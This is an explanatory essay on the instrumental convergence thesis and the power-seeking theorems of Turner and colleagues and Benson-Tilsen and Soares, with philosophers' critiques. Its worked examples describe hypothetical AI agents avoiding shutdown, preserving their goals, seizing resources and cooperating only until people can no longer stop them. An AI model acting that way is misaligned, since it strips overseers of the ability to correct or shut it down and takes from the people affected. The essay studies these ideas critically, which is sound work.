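# What academic philosophers added to insiders' criticism of instrumental convergence

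## What does the instrumental convergence thesis claim, and which argument depends on it?

The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same means, because those means are useful for a wide range of final goals. The usual examples are staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety use the thesis to predict the behaviour of machines whose goals they do not know, for example that such a machine will probably try to stay switched on. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed the idea in 2007 and 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its name and standard wording in 2012. It has since become a main support for the argument that advanced AI could permanently take control of the future away from humanity.

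A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it values as a means. If a man saves up for a train ticket to visit his sister, the visit is a final goal, or close to one, while the savings and the ticket are instrumental. "Agent" has a loose meaning in this literature. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes artificial agents to be, very roughly, systems that have aims in the outside world and beliefs about it, and that do what they expect will best serve those aims.

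Many authors model such agents as maximisers of expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. For example, a delivery robot might give a delivered parcel a utility of 1 and anything else 0. If its chance of delivering the parcel is 90 percent by the main road and 70 percent by a short cut, it takes the main road. Tarsney notes that the model is an assumption about how agents choose their means and is compatible with any ranking of outcomes.

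In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) paired the convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which does not determine an agent's final goal. A machine could out-think every human and care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, and it does not establish which goals are probable. Bostrom added in a footnote that it does not imply that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligent agent a particular goal.

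Some philosophers reject even the possibility claim when intelligence is understood in a richer sense. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) report Müller and Cannon's view that a generally intelligent system would reflect on its goals and revise them towards ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues reply that many intelligent people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such self-examination.

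If orthogonality holds, we can infer almost nothing about a machine's goals from its intelligence. Bostrom saw three ways we could still predict its behaviour. We could use the goal its designers chose, if they succeeded in giving it that goal, or human motives, if they copied a human mind along with its motives. Otherwise, we could consider what would be useful to the machine whatever its goal.

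### From Omohundro's drives to Bostrom's list

Omohundro (2007) had already asked that question in *The Basic AI Drives*. (Most authors date the paper 2008, because it appeared in a conference volume that February.) He called the convergent means "drives" and defined them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His stock example, used in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 presentation, is a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play chess when it is switched off, so being switched off scores very low on its utility function, and it will act to prevent that. It will also guard its utility function against changes, because with other goals it would play less chess. And it will collect space, time, energy and matter, because having more of them helps with almost any goal.

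Omohundro argued, rather than assumed, that self-improving systems would turn themselves into expected-utility maximisers. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving between them, burning fuel without ever ending up better off by its own standards. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove faults like this, provided the repair did not take too many resources. He also allowed exceptions to goal preservation. For example, an agent in a conflict might make itself actually want to retaliate, and show this to its opponent to deter attack.

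Years later, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) condensed the case to the claim that if your goal is to play good chess, and you play none once you are off, you should try to stop people from turning you off. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed the logic. The argument goes directly from the claim that being off is bad to the conclusion that you should try to prevent it, and omits the possible downsides of trying.

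Bostrom kept the underlying idea but dropped the word "drive" because it suggested a psychological tug to him. He remarked that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for modern humans, yet nobody would say that people have a drive to do it. His own list of convergent instrumental goals has five entries, and he qualified nearly all of them.

- Self-preservation: an agent that is still around can usually do more for a goal that lies in the future. Software that can copy itself may care little about the survival of any one copy.
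- Goal preservation: an agent is more likely to advance its present final goals later on if it still has them. It may change them anyway, for instance to win the trust of partners who can see what it wants.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning leads to better decisions. But thinking takes time and memory, and an agent with reliable expert advisers may need little more of its own.
- Technology: better methods turn the same inputs into more of what the agent wants. The agent has to set the gain against the cost of developing the technology and learning to use it.
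- Resources: matter, energy and computing power serve almost any project. An agent that has no cheap way to gather them, or that arrives after its rivals have divided them up, may find the effort not worth making.

Bostrom thought the argument applied most strongly to a superintelligent agent without serious rivals, which could acquire further resources more and more easily. Even a machine whose goal was to have exactly 32 paperclips might then keep acquiring resources to check its count again and again, if it had no better use for them.

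Tarsney observes that the concept of power plays little explicit role in either Omohundro's 2008 paper or Bostrom's 2012 one, and that later researchers made it the general heading for these instrumental goals. Of those researchers, Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had the most influence on the argument about catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he treated each entry on Bostrom's list as something that promotes an agent's power to achieve its objectives, and suggested thinking of power as the number of options an agent has. Bales and colleagues likewise call the listed means "power-seeking subgoals".

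Using "power" as an umbrella term makes the thesis easier to state, but also easier to make trivial. Carlsmith himself wrote that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, then it is trivially useful, but so are birthday candles that cost nothing. On that definition, what counts as power also varies with the agent's ends, and an agent can gain power without humanity losing any.

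### Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit

Bostrom's official definition has two halves. He first asserts that there are several instrumental values whose attainment would make success more likely for many final goals in many situations. He then adds, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he changed "many intelligent agents" to "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents" but kept the word "implying".

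David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, names the two halves of the thesis separately. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help an agent achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Gallow makes the same distinction, but calls the claim about usefulness the "convergent instrumental value thesis" and reserves "instrumental convergence thesis" for the claim that pursuing such things is likely to be rational.

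For a law degree, Goal Realization is true of nearly everyone, but Goal Pursuit is true of very few. The degree would help a baker with her lease, a violinist with his recording contract and a birdwatcher who wants to stop a car park being built on a marsh. Hardly any of them will enrol, because a degree takes years they would rather spend baking, playing and watching birds.

In terms of expected utility, Goal Realization compares having something with lacking it, while Goal Pursuit compares trying to get it, including all the drawbacks and risks of the attempt, with everything else the agent could do instead. If the delivery robot's owner switches it off on one trip in ten, its chance of delivering by the main road falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so a disabled switch would help. But if the owner has probability *q* of catching the robot tampering, and will then scrap it, tampering gives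 a (1 − *q*) × 0.9 chance of delivery, which beats 0.81 only if *q* is below 10 percent. At a 25 percent risk of being caught, the chance of delivery is 0.675, and the robot does better to leave the switch alone.

Besides costs and risks, an agent's other goals can keep it from pursuing something useful to it. Thorstad points out that agents have several goals at once. He writes that money would serve many of his, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A robot that cares only about parcels has no such values. We cannot tell from the definition of convergence whether real AI systems will resemble that robot, because that depends on their goals.

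Gallow reports hearing defenders reply in conversation that a superintelligence could acquire resources and technology at such low cost that it would pursue those that humans leave alone. He answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires, which orthogonality was supposed to leave open. His answer seems right about costs in that sense, but it does not fully address risks. The robot's chance of getting caught, *q*, depends on its skill and its owner's vigilance, so greater ability could lower *q* without changing what the robot wants.

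Carlsmith had made a similar point in answering the objection that most humans do not seem especially hungry for power. He replied that few people devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Gallow's example is that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, though he is not at all likely to try to become one. Both accept that whether an agent pursues power depends on what it must give up to get it. They disagree about how often an advanced AI will be able to gain power while giving up little, and the inference in Bostrom's definition does not settle that. Bostrom had considered such trade-offs for each goal on his list, but his general statement of the thesis leaves them out.

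Only Goal Pursuit predicts what machines will do, so, as Gallow stresses, any argument that disaster is the default outcome has to rely on it. Yet many authors define the thesis as a claim about usefulness alone. Bales and colleagues, for example, define instrumental convergence as the claim that certain subgoals are useful for a wide variety of final goals, and then say that "we might expect" advanced systems to pursue them. A reader who accepts the claim about usefulness, which is hard to deny, can easily accept the prediction along with it.

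### The argument that needs the forecast

Carlsmith's report contains the version of the argument that philosophers most often examine. It has six premises, all about the period up to 2070, and each assumes that the earlier ones are true. Somewhat shortened, they are:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, that plan in pursuit of objectives, and that understand what gaining power over people would do for those objectives.
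2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
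6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of the whole chain at about 5 percent in April 2021 and raised the estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022.

Premises 3 and 4, which Thorstad calls Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking, depend on convergence. As Thorstad explains, proponents usually defend Power-Seeking by arguing that power is valuable to agents with many different goals. They usually defend Alignment Difficulty by arguing that designers will struggle to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable. Premises 5 and 6 require a stronger claim than Goal Pursuit. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and it says that agents would pursue such means to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity.

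Carlsmith's version of convergence is narrower than Bostrom's. He claims that a capable system that already plans in pursuit of objectives its designers did not intend will, "in general and by default", seek power in unintended ways on at least some of the inputs it could face. He does not ask what most possible goals would favour, and he tries to avoid relying on utility maximisation. He calls his claim empirical and describes how it could fail. For example, an AI in charge of an electrical grid might scheme to send all the current to one town but never consider a plan that involves gaining power, perhaps because its training had steered it away from such plans. He is sympathetic to the claim overall, but he lists this part of the argument among his top candidates for where the abstractions might mislead.

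The worry about power-seeking AI could be justified even if the thesis is false. Bales and colleagues note that people might deliberately give AI systems power-seeking goals, and Carlsmith mentions that training might produce systems that want power for its own sake. An argument based on these possibilities would need evidence about designers and training methods. Convergence is appealing because it would allow a forecast without such evidence, from the structure of goals and means alone, and several researchers have tried to prove versions of it as mathematical theorems. The forecast is still in use. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, includes among its five core claims that AIs with long-term goals may be inclined to seek power.

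Two groups have criticised the inference that an AI will pursue certain subgoals because they are useful to it. The earlier criticism came mostly from insiders, meaning people who work in AI safety and write mainly for that community, whatever their degree or employer. Academic philosophers, among them Gallow, Thorstad and Tarsney, mostly joined from 2023 onwards and used decision theory. What did the philosophers add that the insiders had not already said, or said better?

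## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

A power-seeking theorem is a mathematical result meant to show that most goals favour gaining power, or keeping options open, in some class of decision problems. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved the best-known ones in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). Alexander Turner, the lead author, was then at Oregon State University, and the group presented the final version at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. Roughly, they showed that in certain simple environments, at least half of the ways of assigning rewards make it best for an agent to go where it has more options. What the theorems imply about AI depends on the technical meanings they give to "options", "power" and "most".

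### States, policies and options

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which is the branch of machine learning where a system learns from rewards. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that sets the probability of each next state based on the current state and the agent's action. A reward function, which represents the agent's final goal, gives every state a number that the agent collects at each time step it spends there.

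Imagine a robot in a corridor. It can switch itself off permanently or enter a room with three charging docks, A, B and C. If it enters, it arrives at dock A. At every later step it can stay where it is or move to another dock, but it can never leave the room. This world has five states: the corridor, off, and the three docks.

A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state, such as "enter the room, move to B and stay there". The discount rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ to the power *t*, so a reward of 8 three steps away is worth 1 to an agent with γ = 0.5 and about 7.8 to one with γ = 0.99.

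Every policy has a visit distribution, which is the amount of discounted time the agent spends in each state. If the robot switches itself off straight away, it spends 1 unit in the corridor, none at the docks, and γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ) units in the off state, which is 9 units when γ = 0.9. We calculate a policy's value by multiplying the time in each state by the reward for that state and adding up the results. An optimal policy is one with the highest value.

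The agent's options in a state *s* are represented formally by F(*s*), the set of all visit distributions it can bring about from there. F(off) has one member, since the robot can only remain off. F(A) has several, including those for staying at A, moving to B for good and moving to C for good. These sets depend on the layout of the world and not on the rewards, so Turner and colleagues can hold the world fixed and ask how the best behaviour changes as the reward function varies.

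### Power as an average over goals

By power, the authors mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they take the best value the agent could get from a state under each reward function, and average over a goal distribution, which is a probability distribution over the reward functions the agent might have. If V(*s*) is the value of an optimal policy starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, then

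Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(*s*) − R(*s*)].

They subtract R(*s*) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total reward into something like a reward per step. Without it, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose we draw the reward for each state independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A robot that is off gets the same reward forever, and that reward is 1/2 on average, so the off state has power 1/2. A robot at dock A can spend all its future steps at whichever dock is best. The highest of three draws is 3/4 on average, so dock A has power 3/4. With two docks its power would be 2/3, and with *k* docks it would be *k*/(*k* + 1).

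The robot has more power at dock A than when it is off only because it can do well under more reward functions there. This is not power over anybody, since there are no people in the robot's world. Power also depends on the goal distribution. If we know for certain that the robot gets a reward of 1 for being off and 0 for everything else, the off state has power 1 and dock A has power 0. So anyone who claims that the room gives the robot more power has to specify for which goal distributions this is true.

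### What "most" means

Turner and colleagues answer that it is true for most goal distributions, in a special sense. They take any goal distribution and consider every way of reshuffling its rewards among the states. They call the resulting collection an orbit. In the simplest case we know the reward function exactly, say 9 for being off, 4 for dock A, 2 for B and 0 for C. One member of its orbit gives 9 to dock A and 4 to being off, and another gives 9 to dock C and 0 to being off.

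The authors compare an orbit to an electorate. For two quantities *f* and *g* that depend on the goal distribution D, they write *f*(D) ≥most *g*(D) if, in the orbit of every D,

the number of members with *f* > *g* is at least the number of members with *f* < *g*.

This is weaker than "most" in everyday English, because an even split is enough. But it has to hold in the orbit of every distribution.

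One more definition lets them compare the options at different states. F(*s*) contains a copy of F(*s*′) if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every visit distribution available from *s*′ into one available from *s*. Swapping the labels "off" and "A" turns "stay off for ever" into "stay at A for ever", which the robot can do from dock A, so F(A) contains a copy of F(off).

The two main results, slightly simplified, are these.

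- States with more options have at least as much power for most permutations: if F(*s*) contains a copy of F(*s*′), then Power(*s*) ≥most Power(*s*′), for every discount rate.
- Moving towards more options tends to be optimal: let P(*s*, *a*) be the probability, under the goal distribution, that action *a* is optimal in state *s*. If the options that follow *a* contain a copy of those that follow *a*′, then P(*s*, *a*) ≥most P(*s*, *a*′), for every discount rate. This requires that the agent can reach the states lying beyond *a* and *a*′ only by taking one of those actions, or an equivalent one.

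If the larger set also contains an extra option that is the single best option for some reward function, the reverse inequalities fail for every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. So in at least one orbit, more reward functions favor the larger set than the smaller one. Other orbits can still be tied, such as the orbit of a reward function that gives every state the same reward.

Within the model, the result about power resembles Goal Realization, because it compares being in one state with being in another. The result about optimal actions resembles Goal Pursuit, because an action is optimal only if no available action is better. The two results need separate proofs because it is not true by definition that optimal agents seek power. In the paper's example, going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going north-east leads to a state with power 2/3. Yet with uniform rewards, north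 is optimal with probability only 1/3, and north-east with probability 2/3. This can happen because power depends on how high the best value is on average, while the probability of being optimal depends on how often one action beats the other.

### Why shutdown loses three times out of four

The robot's choice becomes a simple count if it is fully patient, meaning that it cares only about its average reward per step in the long run. Then only the state where it ends up matters. Take four different rewards, say 9, 4, 2 and 0, and distribute them over off, A, B and C. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to do this. The 9 falls on the off state in 6 of them and on one of the docks in the other 18. So the robot presses the switch in 6 placements and enters the room in 18, or 3 out of 4. (The corridor has a reward too, but the robot leaves the corridor in any case.)

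The particular numbers don't matter, as long as they differ. With *k* docks, the best state is in the room in *k* of every *k* + 1 placements. With 999 docks, the robot would switch itself off in only one placement in a thousand.

The proof works by swapping rewards. If being off is best in a placement, swapping the rewards for off and dock A makes dock A best, so the robot goes into the room. Different placements remain different after the swap, so at least as many placements favour the room as favour the switch. Swapping off with B or C works the same way, and the three swaps produce sets of placements that do not overlap, which gives the ratio of 3 to 1.

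Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that more swaps always mean a stronger tendency, which Turner and colleagues had left open. For a small world where an agent can settle in any of four states, one of them shutdown, they showed that at least three quarters of permutations favour avoiding shutdown, up from the earlier guarantee of a half.

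The count depends on how patient the robot is. A robot with γ = 0 looks only one step ahead, so it compares being off with being at dock A and ignores the other docks. It presses the switch in 12 of the 24 placements. The theorem about optimal actions still holds for this robot, because "most" in the theorem includes an even split.

For fully patient agents, Turner and colleagues could also drop part of the copying requirement. They only had to compare the states, or cycles of states, in which the agent can end up, and the routes to them no longer had to match. This let them apply the theory to Pac-Man, the video game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. They kept the rules of movement but replaced the usual score with arbitrary reward functions. If a ghost is directly to the left, going left leads to one "game over" state, while the other directions leave thousands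 of possible endings open. So most reward functions make it best not to die immediately, even though few of them resemble the real score.

The authors draw the same conclusion about shutdown wherever the model represents it as a state the agent cannot leave. The conclusion is about where agents end up, not which states they pass through. A patient robot will tend not to stay forever on one particular spot in a room, but it may well cross that spot on its way somewhere else. It cannot pass through the off state in the same way, because it could never leave.

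### From a count to a probability

Three quarters is a share of placements, and we can read it as the probability that a robot will avoid its switch only if every placement is equally likely, as is the case under some goal distributions. The uniform distribution from the calculation of power treats all states alike, so shuffling leaves it unchanged and its orbit has only one member. The theorem's claim about most members of an orbit must then hold for that distribution, which gives an inequality between actual probabilities.

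Engineers are unlikely to assign rewards in that way. Suppose they want the robot to switch itself off, and they manage to attach the highest reward to the off state 99 times in 100. Then the robot will press its switch with a probability of 99 percent. The theorem still holds, because 18 of the 24 placements still favour the docks.

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that "most" gives each member of an orbit equal weight, although people may be likelier to specify some members than others. Without any prior information, they wrote, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under the conditions of the theorems. But we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They added that designers might still find it hard to pick out rewards that do not favour harmful power-seeking. That may be right, but it is a claim about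 engineering that the theorems neither use nor support.

Keeping options open also differs from taking things from people. The authors only conjectured that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and said they did not yet formally understand when such agents would disempower anyone. Thorstad later based an objection on this difference.

### Resources spread over regions

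An older theorem is directly about taking resources. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, wrote it up in 2015 and published it in workshop proceedings the next year. MIRI described the model as "not intended to be surprising" in *New paper* (2015), the blog post announcing the work. The model was meant to make Omohundro's argument precise enough for people to test their objections against it.

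In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) imagine a universe divided into regions. At each time step, an agent distributes a stock of resources among the regions and acts in each of them. More resources make more actions possible, and some actions produce new resources. The agent assigns each region a utility based on the region's final state and chooses the strategy with the highest total utility.

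Benson-Tilsen and Soares's main concept is a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that returns all the resources the agent puts in and at some point yields extra. Their example is building solar panels, which takes a lot of energy at first and later returns it. They prove three theorems, which I will state for a region called *h*.

- If the agent does not care what happens in *h*, and a cheap lunch there fits in with some optimal strategy for the rest of the universe, then at least one optimal strategy extracts resources from *h*.
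- If, in addition, those resources would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without any resources from outside, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from *h*.
- The same is true of an agent that does care about *h*, provided that the gain elsewhere is greater than the largest difference that the state of *h* could make to its utility.

Suppose the agent can reach a utility of 100 in the other regions without outside resources, and 130 with the resources from *h*. If the state of *h* can change the agent's total utility by at most 20, every optimal strategy takes something from *h*, since 130 is more than 100 + 20. If it can change the total by 40, the theorem does not apply, and the agent may leave *h* alone.

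To study how much the agent will take, which these theorems do not settle, the authors built a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but gives some regions more weight than others. If region *h* has no weight and there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip, the agent burns every bit in *h* except perhaps one. If *h* has some weight, the agent burns the bits in *h* or sets them to 1, leaving at most one 0.

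Now suppose that people live in *h* and want its bits arranged in a particular way. They will probably be disappointed whether or not the agent cares about *h*. But this assumes that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, a premise that the authors take from earlier work and do not prove.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares state what an agent will do if its goal meets certain conditions. Unlike Turner and colleagues, they do not count goals, and they rely on informal argument for how many meet the conditions. Their theorems account for the resources a plan uses through the definition of a "cheap lunch", which excludes plans that permanently use up resources. To argue that a powerful machine would find cheap lunches on Earth, they point out that each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the plants and other living matter on an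 average square metre hold around 100 million joules. They think it implausible that a superintelligent machine would use more resources collecting this energy than the energy was worth to it.

They apply the same reasoning to trade. A machine that is indifferent to the human region will trade with people only as long as trade gets it more than taking things by force or other means. So it might cooperate while it is weak and stop once people can no longer prevent it from rearranging the region.

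### Agents that do not choose the best option

Both theorems so far are about perfect maximisers. Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 paper is mainly about agents that optimise less hard, which we might hope would be less drawn to power. They found that an agent's tendency to seek power depends on whether we can redirect its choices by changing its goal, a property they call retargetability.

They illustrate it with a simplified Pac-Man who has three possible fates: a ghost kills him, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. We can assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in six ways. For each decision rule, the table gives the number of assignments in which survival is more likely than death, equally likely, or less likely.

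| Rule of choice | Survival likelier | Equal | Death likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick the lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Favour higher utilities, but with some randomness | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Pick an outcome at random, ignoring utility | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always pick the ghost | 0 | 0 | 6 |

An agent that picks the worst outcome survives as often as one that picks the best, because it goes to the ghost only when the ghost has the lowest utility. The agent in the fourth row is a satisficer, which accepts anything good enough. When the ghost is worth 10 or 5, one fruit also passes the threshold, and the satisficer is equally likely to choose either. When the ghost is worth 0, the satisficer always chooses a fruit. Only the last agent goes to the ghost whatever the utilities are.

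In general, suppose there are *n* permutations, each of which turns every goal that makes the agent favour a set of outcomes X into a goal that makes it favour another set Y. If the resulting goals are all different, the agent's rule of choice is *n*-fold retargetable from X to Y. Turner and Tadepalli use the same swapping argument as before to prove that, for such a rule, at least *n* times as many goals in every orbit make the agent favour Y as make it favour X. For the fully patient robot in the corridor, X is being off, Y is being at a dock, and *n* is 3. The result covers every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, provided that Y contains *n* copies of X.

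It also covers rules that an agent acquires through training, if the training is good enough. The paper's example is a learning algorithm that plays Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The algorithm is rewarded for the items it holds at the end. The first room contains only a key, so if the agent can find the best outcome, at least three times as many permutations of the item rewards favour leaving the room as favour staying. But DQN, a 2015 learning algorithm, never managed to pick up the key. It stays in the first room whatever the items are worth, so we can't retarget it by changing the rewards. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that searches the game much more thoroughly, is probably highly retargetable.

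Turner and Tadepalli speculate from this that better training methods will tend to be more retargetable, since a good method is partly one that can make a system do many different tasks. If so, advanced agents would seek power under most settings of their reward function, and today's agents may seem harmless only because they can't yet carry out the necessary plans. The mathematics shows that retargetability leads to a tendency across goals, but the claim that real training becomes more retargetable as it improves rests on examples like these.

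The result also depends on what we shuffle. At the start of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible moves, including climbing down a ladder. Suppose the other four are fatal. If we shuffle rewards among the moves, four fifths of the placements favour a move that kills the player. If we instead shuffle rewards among the situations the player can eventually reach, most placements favour the ladder and survival. The authors consider the second kind of agent, which chooses by outcomes, both more useful and more worrying.

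### What the theorems assume

The theorems are mathematically correct, but each applies only where its assumptions hold. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) also lists a 2023 result by Krakovna and Kramar that builds on Turner and colleagues' work, but the assumptions below are those of the three papers described here.

- The world in Turner and colleagues' model has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
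- The agent follows an optimal policy. Turner and Tadepalli replace this assumption with retargetability.
- Goals attach rewards to states or outcomes. Each permutation of the rewards counts once, including those that no engineer would choose.
- The larger set of options contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one. Irregular chance events can spoil the match, and Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries needed for their results at every discount rate as hard to satisfy.
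- The modeller has already decided what counts as a separate state. If we treat the three docks as a single state, the share of placements in which the robot avoids its switch falls from 3/4 to 1/2.
- In Turner and colleagues' model, only one agent makes choices. Any people are part of the rules by which the world changes.
- In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, and the agent's utility is a sum over regions. The agent finds the best strategy however complicated it is. It also stands outside the regions, so nothing that happens in them can destroy it unless the modeller adds a special rule.

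## Which limits of the theorems did AI safety researchers report themselves?

AI safety researchers had reported many limits of the power-seeking theorems before academic philosophers wrote about them. Some are mathematical limits on which worlds and agents the theorems cover. Others concern relevance, because a theorem can be correct and still be of little use for understanding a trained neural network.

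### Limits stated in the paper

In their closing discussion, Turner and colleagues acknowledged that most real tasks are partially observable (the agent can't see the whole state of the world) and that even superhuman trained systems rarely find the optimal policy. They expected their main conclusions to generalise anyway, but cautioned that the results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power".

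An appendix shows how much the assumption of optimality can matter. Under some policy, you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that this gives you the power to win the lottery. In the appendix's example, an agent can go left or right. On the left, half of its actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right there are three final states, but two of them can each be reached by only one action out of 10^(10^10), a one followed by ten billion zeros. All the other actions lead to the third.

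If the rewards are uniformly distributed and the agent is fully patient, an optimal agent has more power on the right (3/4) than on the left (2/3). An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so for this agent the right side has only one outcome and gives it power 1/2, less than it has on the left. The authors suggest measuring a limited agent's power by the best policies it knows, but their main theorems do not use this measure.

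Turner soon removed part of the restriction on what the agent can observe. In *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments*, a post from August 2021, he explained that the theorems hold whenever an agent maximises expected utility over finite sets of lotteries, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. This covered agents that observe only part of the world if their goals are about what they observe, but not yet if their goals are about the world itself.

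### A car on a one-way street

Carlsmith (2022), in *Video and transcript of presentation on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, cited the theorems as one of three reasons to believe in instrumental convergence. A commenter called Ofer objected under the transcript, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the theorems were limited in ways the paper had not reasonably explained. Ofer had spent more than 40 hours on the paper and had already debated it at length with Turner in 2021. The comment listed four limits:

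- The theorems generally do not apply where chance affects what happens.
- They may not apply where the agent can go round in a loop, or stay in a state that it could also leave.
- They do not apply in states from which the agent can take a reversible action, meaning one that lets it come back.
- They do not apply where only the less powerful action leads to a loop of a certain length.

One of Ofer's examples from 2021 is a car on a one-way street:

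space 1 → space 2 → space 3 → space 4 → scrapyard

At each parking space the car can stay or drive on to the next place, but it can never go back, and once in the scrapyard it can never leave. Suppose future rewards count as much as immediate ones, and we draw the reward for each place uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Where the car is | Its power there | Share of reward placements in which it should drive on |
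|---|---|---|
| Space 1 | 5/6 | 4/5 |
| Space 2 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| Space 3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Space 4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Scrapyard | 1/2 | cannot drive on |

The car keeps the most power by staying where it is, since it can always drive on later. But in the first three spaces, driving on at once is best for most placements. So the action that preserves the most power is not always best for most goals.

Turner replied that most cars still avoid the scrapyard, which has the highest reward in only one placement out of five. Both were right, because the theorem about where patient agents end up applies to the street, but we can't use it to predict the car's next move. Turner explained that such a prediction requires the two actions to lead to separate sets of places where the agent can settle, like a fork in the road. Staying in space 1 and driving on do not form a fork, because a car that stays can still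 reach every later space. He agreed that the paper needed to state this principle more clearly. The published version describes such forks and calls them "reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions".

The robot in the corridor has to choose between the switch and the room only because it can't leave the room once it enters. If it could, it might enter, come back and then switch itself off, so the two sets would overlap. In most placements it would still end up somewhere other than the off state. So Ofer's objection about reversible actions mainly limits what we can infer about an agent's next step.

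The objection about loops arises because the theorems require the larger set of options to contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one. A loop of three states is still a loop of three states after relabelling. If the less powerful action leads to such a loop and the other action doesn't, no copy exists, however many other options the second action offers.

Chance is a more serious problem for the theorems. Suppose the corridor leads to two docks, A and B, and the floor is slippery. Whichever dock the robot aims for, it has a 90 percent chance of ending up there for good and a 10 percent chance of ending up at the other. But the switch always works. No relabelling can turn a certain outcome into a gamble, so the theorems do not apply.

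Their conclusion is also false for some goals. Suppose the three rewards are 10, 9.5 and 0. If being off is worth 9.5 and the docks are worth 10 and 0, the robot can expect at most 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the docks, so it presses the switch. It presses the switch in 4 of the 6 possible placements, compared with only 2 on a dry floor. However small the chance of slipping, some rewards produce this reversal.

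Turner and colleagues had acknowledged this problem, and Turner answered Ofer that worlds that almost have the right symmetries should also almost obey the theorems. In this example, he is right if we draw the rewards uniformly, because the probability that a dock is best falls only from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. But the theorems' stronger claim, that the majority holds for every set of rewards, fails if the floor is even slightly slippery. Ofer made the same point about the paper's Pac-Man example, which depends on ghosts that move predictably. If a ghost moves at random, the player can be certain of dying now but can't be certain of reaching any particular later ending.

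Another of Ofer's arguments in the 2021 debate was about what counts as a state. If a security camera films the robot's room and its recording is treated as part of the world, no state can recur, because the recording keeps growing. If every action also always opens up equally many new states, every state gives the agent the same power, and there is no longer a particular action that most goals favour. Ofer thought it made no sense that adding a record of events should abolish instrumental convergence.

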